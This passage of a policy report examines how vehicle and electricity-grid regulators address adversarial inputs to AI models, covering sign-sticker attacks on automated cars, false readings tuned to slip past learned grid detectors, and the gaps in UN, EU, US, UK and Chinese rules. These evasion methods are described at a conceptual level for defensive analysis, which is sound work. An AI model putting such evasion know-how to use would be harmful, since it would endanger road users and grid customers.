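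UN regulators are working on a text specifically for vehicles. In March 2025 the UK, also on behalf of Germany, proposed a working group on AI. Approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to *AI*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. According to the site, the group's draft lists risks with examples of how to manage them, and in June 2026 France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" on the list. The examples are illustrative, so even the finished document may not contain a test or threshold.

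### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted the same rules under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

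The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not in force at the end of 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months after that notice unless more than one fifth of those countries object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, applies to manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

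The rules require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They contain few fixed limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the safety-case approach with a single performance metric. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

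The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This benchmark can be applied without deciding whether stickers on a stop sign are a safety or a security problem. If a careful driver would still recognise the sign and stop, a car that drives on does not meet the benchmark, whether a vandal or an attacker put up the stickers.

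The new rules apply only from SAE Level 3 up. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver can look away. Sign displays like those on the four tested production cars are driver assistance, so the rules do not apply to them, although Regulation 155 still covers the cars' cybersecurity.

Some of the new requirements may be hard to enforce at first. The UK pointed out in a September 2026 paper that Regulation 185 contains some requirements without instructions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the related problem that it is difficult to see how end-to-end models reach decisions. An assessor who watches a car using such a model run a stop sign may be unable to tell whether the model missed the sign or recognised it and drove on. Countries are preparing a guidance document for possible adoption in March 2027.

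### National and EU approval

The European Commission (2022) set the EU approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents and safety management, and the car undergoes track and road tests. According to Europalov, manufacturers can normally register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this limit for automated valet parking, effective 24 March 2026. The amendment matters little for sticker attacks on stop signs, because cars encounter few of these signs while parking themselves in garages.

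In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. No federal standard requires a car to recognise a stop sign. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a study of how 81 existing standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. The United States voted for the global regulation, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may still decline to adopt it after its own national process. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and testing methods among the topics, but not cybersecurity.

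The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle that can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives and commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information. The detailed approval procedure depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027.

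China had drafted a mandatory standard for automated driving by June 2026 and was putting it through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). It includes standardised test scenarios, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard's requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will be more detailed than the global ones. A separate cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new models since January 2026. Unlike Regulation 155, it prescribes test methods, but these cover connections, communications, software updates and stored data rather than what the cameras see.

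| Rules | Tests | Audits | Manufacturer's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Authority tests a sample of security measures | Management system, at least every three years | Signed, then checked by the authority |
| UN Regulation 185 (from 2027) | Virtual, track and road | Safety management system | Safety case, checked by the authority |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Track and road | Safety management system | Documents, checked by the authority |
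| US federal standards | None by the government before sale | None before sale | Sufficient for sale |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on further regulations | Depends on further regulations | Not sufficient alone |
| China, draft standard | Standardised scenarios | Part of the UN approach on which it builds | Not sufficient alone |

### A safety case for reading stop signs

The operator of a driverless taxi that works in one city might claim that the taxi does not endanger anyone at a junction with a stop sign, even if someone has altered the sign. The table breaks this claim into five steps.

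| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The camera system finds worn, dirty and partly covered signs in time to brake | Track and road tests at normal speeds | Rare combinations of weather and damage |
| **Weakest step:** no sticker that an attacker is likely to use hides the sign for the whole approach | Closed-loop tests with published stickers and with new ones designed against this car | Stickers that nobody has tried |
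| If the camera misses the sign, the map tells the car to stop | Map checks and test drives with sign detection switched off | New and temporary signs |
| If the camera and the map both fail, the car still gives way to crossing traffic | LiDAR and radar tests | Fast vehicles hidden behind buildings |
| The operator notices missed signs and corrects the cause | Logs that compare the camera with the map | Signs that are not on the map |

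The weakest step in a safety case is the inference from tested attacks to new ones, and more testing of the same attacks cannot repair it. If the car makes 300 approaches to altered signs without crossing the stop line, the operator can be 95% confident that those stickers work less than 1% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. But the result does not cover new stickers. In the main simulations described earlier, the car always stopped for signs with published attack patterns but often failed to stop once researchers had redesigned the patterns. A safety case based on the older patterns would have looked sound. Certified robustness could replace some of this testing, but existing guarantees cover only limited changes, such as a single small patch.

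The operator would do better to rely on a map of stop signs. Suppose an attacker's sticker hides the sign from the detector in half of all approaches, and the map lacks one stop sign in 200. At a randomly chosen junction, the detector and the map both fail in 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.25% of approaches. However, an attacker can target a temporary sign at roadworks that is not on the map, and the car would then miss the sign in 50% of approaches. A taxi operator could update the map every day and keep its cars away from unmapped roadworks. This would be harder for the maker of a private car that drives anywhere, so the same sign detector may be acceptable in the taxi but not in the private car.

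Monitoring after sale may not detect the problem either. The European Commission tested two warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on records that included 1,402 crashes. Both signs separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with scores of 0.883 and 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But neither would show that a car had run a stop sign at an empty junction, because there would be nothing nearby to hit. To detect that mistake, the operator would need to compare each drive with the map or have people review the recordings.

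### What developers publish

Developers publish little about manipulated inputs. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released the framework of its safety case in 2021. The framework includes a claim that the vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, but it omits the evidence for its claims. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, included cybersecurity in a 2020 description of its safety methods but gave no failure rate for altered signs.

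Most public results come from outside researchers, and manufacturers have usually responded only afterwards. Tesla dismissed the false-lane attack because drivers can take over, but that argument would not apply to a car without a driver. Researchers who put stickers in front of four production cars agreed not to name the models, so buyers cannot learn which car failed.

Companies may run such tests without publishing the results. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers submit their test results to the authority, which must keep trade secrets confidential. Publishing a successful attack could also help someone repeat it. Without revealing the patterns, a company could still publish how many attack designs it tried, whether the testers knew the model's internals and how often the car crossed the line.

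### Whether to prescribe a robustness test

A compulsory test would force every manufacturer to consider the sticker, including those that would otherwise leave it out of their risk assessments. It would also let cars be compared and give approval authorities something definite to check, which would help with the lack of expertise that the UK and Germany described.

The main objection is that manufacturers would prepare for the test rather than for attackers. Some defences for image classifiers have already had this problem, scoring well against a standard set of attacks but worse against a new one. A test based on published stickers might also be too easy. Three of the four production cars described earlier would have passed it, but nobody knows whether they could resist a sticker designed for them.

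Some regulators prefer to avoid detailed tests for other reasons. The AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators in North America, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training and testing, instead of testing each AI product. Manufacturers would then not need a new approval for each model update. However, a company can follow a careful process and still produce a detector that a sticker fools.

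Regulators could prescribe a test procedure without specifying the design of the stickers placed on the stop sign. An independent laboratory would get access to the model's internals and a fixed period, such as four weeks, to design new stickers. It would then count how often the car crossed the stop line at normal speeds. Manufacturers could not prepare for a known pattern, and the test would measure the car's behaviour instead of its recognition of signs in single camera frames. Regulation 155 already provides part of the legal basis, because it requires manufacturers to give authorities, in confidence, enough information for their checks and requires authorities to test a sample of the security measures. The result would still depend on the laboratory's skill, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test after any retraining that changed how the car recognises signs.

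## Security and AI rules for electricity grids

Electricity regulators do not test models against false inputs. Their security rules protect the computers, user accounts and communication links that carry data to a model, but mostly leave utilities to judge whether the data are true. The EU's AI Act addresses the model, but it covers only some grid models and does not yet include a test for them.

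Suppose a control room runs a learned detector alongside the bad data test. An attacker lowers the readings for lines 1–3 and 2–3 of the three-bus grid by about 6 megawatts each, and adjusts them until the detector outputs "normal". The operator now believes both lines carry less power than they do. Several texts could apply, depending on the country, but not all are binding.

| Text | Status | What it mainly protects |
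|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards | Binding in the United States and much of Canada | Computers, access and some communication links of the high-voltage grid |
| EU network code on cybersecurity | Binding | Systems that matter for electricity flows between countries |
| NIS2, an EU directive | Binding through national law | Networks and information systems of energy companies and other essential services |
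| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Industrial control systems and their devices |
| IEC 62351 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Power-system communications |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply | People and property affected by high-risk AI |
| Government guidance on AI in control systems | Voluntary | Industrial sites that use AI |

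### Authentic messages with false contents

Under IEC 62351, a substation device can attach to each message a code calculated from its contents and a secret key. The control room repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This stops an attacker who changes a reading on its way to the control room. But an attacker who has taken over the device can change the reading before the device calculates the code, so the message passes the check.

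IEC 62443 covers more of the control system, including who can log in, what each user may do and how the network is divided. It also requires a system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect control. A simple range check would reject a reading of 9,000 megawatts on a line built for 25, but not a reading of 14 when the true flow is 20. The system must also be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. A false reading of 14 would not trigger that fallback, because the misled detector would appear to be working normally.

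### What the North American standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, describes them as results-based, which means each utility chooses its own technology and methods. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*.

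The standards cover access to buildings and networks, software updates, changes to system settings, incident response and recovery. Whether they would have protected the readings in the example depends on where the attacker changed them.

| Where the attacker changes the data | Can message authentication detect it? | Do the CIP standards require protection there? |
|---|---|---|
| On the link from a substation to a control centre | Yes | Not under the standard for communication links |
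| On the link between two control centres | Yes | Yes |
| Inside a substation device | No | Yes, but the requirements depend on the site's rating |
| Inside the control centre, after the authentication check | No | Yes, with the strictest rules for the most important centres |
| At an outside weather supplier | No | Generally not |

Grid security rules leave a serious gap in the protection of substation data. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) explains that CIP-012, the standard for communication links, applies only between control centres. Readings from substations often travel over lines leased from telephone companies, in protocols that often lack encryption and integrity checks. The roadmap proposes a study on extending protection to substation links.

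Another gap comes from how the standards rate computer systems. FERC notes that most of the systems covered count as "low impact" and therefore face fewer requirements. It approved tighter rules for them in March 2026 in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). But NERC points out that even the new version only suggests multi-factor authentication for remote access to these systems. Many smaller wind and solar plants, the kind that the attackers in Poland damaged, fall below the standards' thresholds altogether.

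Forecasting models may also fall outside the CIP standards, which focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An error in a day-ahead demand forecast can take many hours to do harm. A state estimator usually meets the 15-minute condition, and a learned detector on the same protected network would share much of its protection. Forecasting models may therefore get the least protection from these standards, although they are the models an outsider could most plausibly attack, by altering weather data.

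CIP-015 will require utilities to monitor traffic inside the most important control networks for signs of intrusion, with deadlines running to September 2030, according to Reliamag. This monitoring could reveal an intruder moving between computers, but it is less likely to reveal a false value in an otherwise normal message. The substation traffic detector described earlier usually missed such values.

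TOP-010, an operating standard outside the CIP series, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires transmission operators to have a process for judging the quality of real-time data, showing control-room staff which data are doubtful, and dealing with those data. Its examples of doubtful data include values outside a set range and values not updated in time. The bad data test could be part of this process, but coordinated false readings pass the test.

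Other changes concern where software runs. FERC (2026) approved 11 updated CIP standards that let utilities use virtual machines, which share hardware. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a proposed "100-series" of standards better suited to cloud services. NERC lists AI among the main uses of the cloud in the sector, so these changes could make it easier to run large models, but moving a model to the cloud does not make its input data more accurate.

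### European security rules

NIS2 requires energy companies to manage the risks to their networks and information systems. Required measures include access control, backups, staff training, supply-chain security and, where appropriate, encryption. Companies must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Under NIS2, an incident includes any event that compromises the authenticity or integrity of data, so falsified readings count even if every computer keeps running. However, the reporting deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A detector that misses the false readings delays the start of those deadlines, perhaps indefinitely.

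The network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, also requires companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries to assess their risks repeatedly. They must apply minimum security controls, or advanced ones for the most critical systems. Transmission operators draft these controls with the help of their European association, and national authorities approve them. If a company's assessment identifies a misled detector as a serious threat, the company must address it. But the code does not require tests with adversarial inputs, so a company that does not consider this threat may not discover that its detector can be misled.

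### Official advice on AI in control systems

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, to have security specialists attack their AI systems regularly, and to watch for signs of manipulation. It sets no pass mark, and all of its advice is voluntary.

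The most useful advice for the misled detector is to train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors. If the true load at bus 3 is 30 megawatts but the false readings show 18, a separate load meter there would expose the difference, unless the attacker had altered it too.

CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to conventional control when an AI system performs too poorly. This would help with a model that has become less accurate over time, but a deceived detector can keep its usual accuracy on everything except the attack. The agency also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system permanent access to that network. This makes it harder for an intruder in the AI system to reach the grid's controls, but the model still receives false readings along with the true ones.

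The guidance advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur, which suits learned detectors well because attacks are rare. It also recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs. After an incident, investigators could compare the logged inputs with records kept at the substation to find where the readings changed.

Utilities may not know that a device contains an AI model. According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models, and suppliers sell devices with built-in models, for example to predict grid frequency. CISA therefore tells operators to demand details of any built-in AI and the ability to switch it off. It also warns that current international AI standards are designed mainly for office and business computing rather than operational technology.

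NERC's roadmap addresses AI only briefly. Its initial list of 34 risks includes attacks on AI tools, with data poisoning as the example. In that scenario, a corrupted training set makes an automatic voltage system adjust transformers back and forth until customers lose power. None of the roadmap's recommendations concerns AI models.

Another risk on the list is closer to the misled detector. An attacker compromises phasor measurement units and gives their data false timestamps. The state estimator then calculates the wrong angles and sets off automatic emergency measures that the grid does not need. On a grid with frequency F, a timing error of Δt changes the measured angle by

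Δθ = 2πF · Δt.

At 60 hertz, a clock error of 0.16 milliseconds shifts a measured angle by 0.06 radians, the same false shift as in the three-bus example. Direct angle measurements are therefore a good defence against false data only if the operator can also trust the clocks that time them.

### Which grid models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

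Recital 55, which helps interpret the law but is not binding, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as those that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Under the recital, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. The table shows how this might apply to the models discussed earlier, though regulators and courts could decide differently.

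| Model | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector used only to find attacks | Not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Learned detector that also finds broken meters | Unclear | It has another purpose, but may not protect the grid directly |
| Stability model that triggers emergency measures | High-risk | It directly protects the grid from collapse |
| Demand forecast | Probably not high-risk | It supports ordinary scheduling |
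| Agent that switches lines | Unclear | The grid may need it to function, but its failure could endanger people or property |

The exclusion for cybersecurity means that companies do not have to treat every virus scanner as a high-risk system. But it may also exempt learned detectors that recognise manipulated data from the act's requirements on manipulated inputs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. These measures should prevent and detect such attacks, and limit and repair their effects. The article lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness.

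This wording covers a perturbation that makes a stability model label an unstable grid "stable". It fits less well if the attacker falsifies the readings so that they consistently describe a different, stable grid. The model's answer is then right for the data it receives, so arguably it has not made a mistake. Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs, which might cover this case if the data feed counts as part of the system. A developer who considered only the model could conclude that whoever runs the meters is responsible for the problem.

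For grid systems, the developer can usually carry out the conformity assessment without an independent body. A system already in service before the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A utility could therefore run an older system for years without meeting Article 15.

### How to turn "robust" into a test

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards on the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems. The European Commission wanted them by April 2025, but they were still drafts that November, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because of the delay. Until the standards are finished, each developer has to decide what "appropriate" means and defend that decision to the authorities.

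General AI standards may not be enough for electricity grids. Xie's *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review that has not been peer-reviewed, finds that the main AI frameworks have little connection to the engineering standards for grid communications and protection. They also do not fully account for the speed of grid decisions, some of which must be validated within milliseconds. Xie adds that many studies measure a model's accuracy without working out how its errors would affect voltage, frequency or reserves.

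A useful test of the learned detector would have to specify at least which meters the attacker controls, how much the attacker knows and how large an error in the state estimate counts as harmful. The number of meters the attacker controls can alone change the result completely, as it did for the hardened detector of Li, Yang and colleagues, so a manufacturer that could choose this number could make the same detector look fairly robust or nearly useless.

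The test should also count only attacks that still achieve their purpose, because it does not matter if a detector misses harmless false data. For a line close to its limit, the laboratory could count an attack as successful only if it hides a real overload.

### Safeguards outside the model

Power grids had safeguards against wrong information long before they used machine-learning models. Xie lists operating limits, redundancy, contingency analysis and coordinated protection among these safeguards. Faster automation would weaken operator confirmation more than the other safeguards, and could also reduce safety margins. Protection relays should remain effective as long as they do not depend on the same data or models as the automation.

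Operators normally run the high-voltage grid so that it can lose any single line or generator without overloading the rest, a rule known as N-1. Suppose each line in the three-bus grid can carry 25 megawatts. With all lines working, two thirds of the power for bus 3 flows over line 1–3 and one third through bus 2, so the grid could deliver 37.5 megawatts. Under N-1, the operator allows only 25 megawatts, because if a line fails, the remaining route must carry all the power.

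The false readings make total demand look 6 megawatts lower than it is, so the operator might let actual demand rise to 31 megawatts. Line 1–3 then carries about 21 megawatts, and no line is overloaded. But if line 1–3 fails, the other two lines have to carry 31 megawatts each, 24% above their limit. The safety margin prevents immediate harm from the attack, but it no longer protects the grid against the loss of that line.

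Better forecasts give utilities a reason to shrink such margins, and Xie lists lower reserves among the benefits of AI forecasting. If actual demand is 9,000 megawatts, a forecast that is 2.5% too low gives 8,775. A 3% reserve raises the scheduled supply to 9,038 megawatts, which is enough, but a 2% reserve leaves it about 50 megawatts short. A utility that reduces its reserve because its model is usually accurate therefore makes it easier for an attacker to cause a shortage with a small, inconspicuous error.

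A conventional protection relay relies on its own local measurements, so false data in the control room cannot prevent it from disconnecting a faulty line. But a relay protects equipment rather than customers. On a large grid, the power from a disconnected line moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

Engineers are also bringing machine learning into the protection systems that disconnect faulty equipment. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by the IEEE PES PSRC engineering committee, includes neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults among the emerging applications. These faults, such as a broken line lying on dry ground, draw so little current that an ordinary relay may miss them. A neural network that detects them could make the grid safer. If the network can only disconnect lines in addition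 to those the relay disconnects, an attacker who fools it might disconnect a healthy line but could not disable the existing protection. If the network can overrule the relay, an attacker might keep a dangerous line switched on.

Operator confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the operator may see the same false readings as the model. It works best when the operator has time to check another source. An operator who receives two switching proposals an hour can phone a substation before approving each one, but one who receives a proposal every minute can do little more than glance at the screen.

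ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents faster decisions as an advantage of learned decision support. Speed helps when a fault is spreading, but it also leaves less time to notice false data. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. A utility could keep confirmation meaningful by requiring an independent measurement before any switching action that would leave the grid unable to survive another failure, while letting routine actions go through faster.
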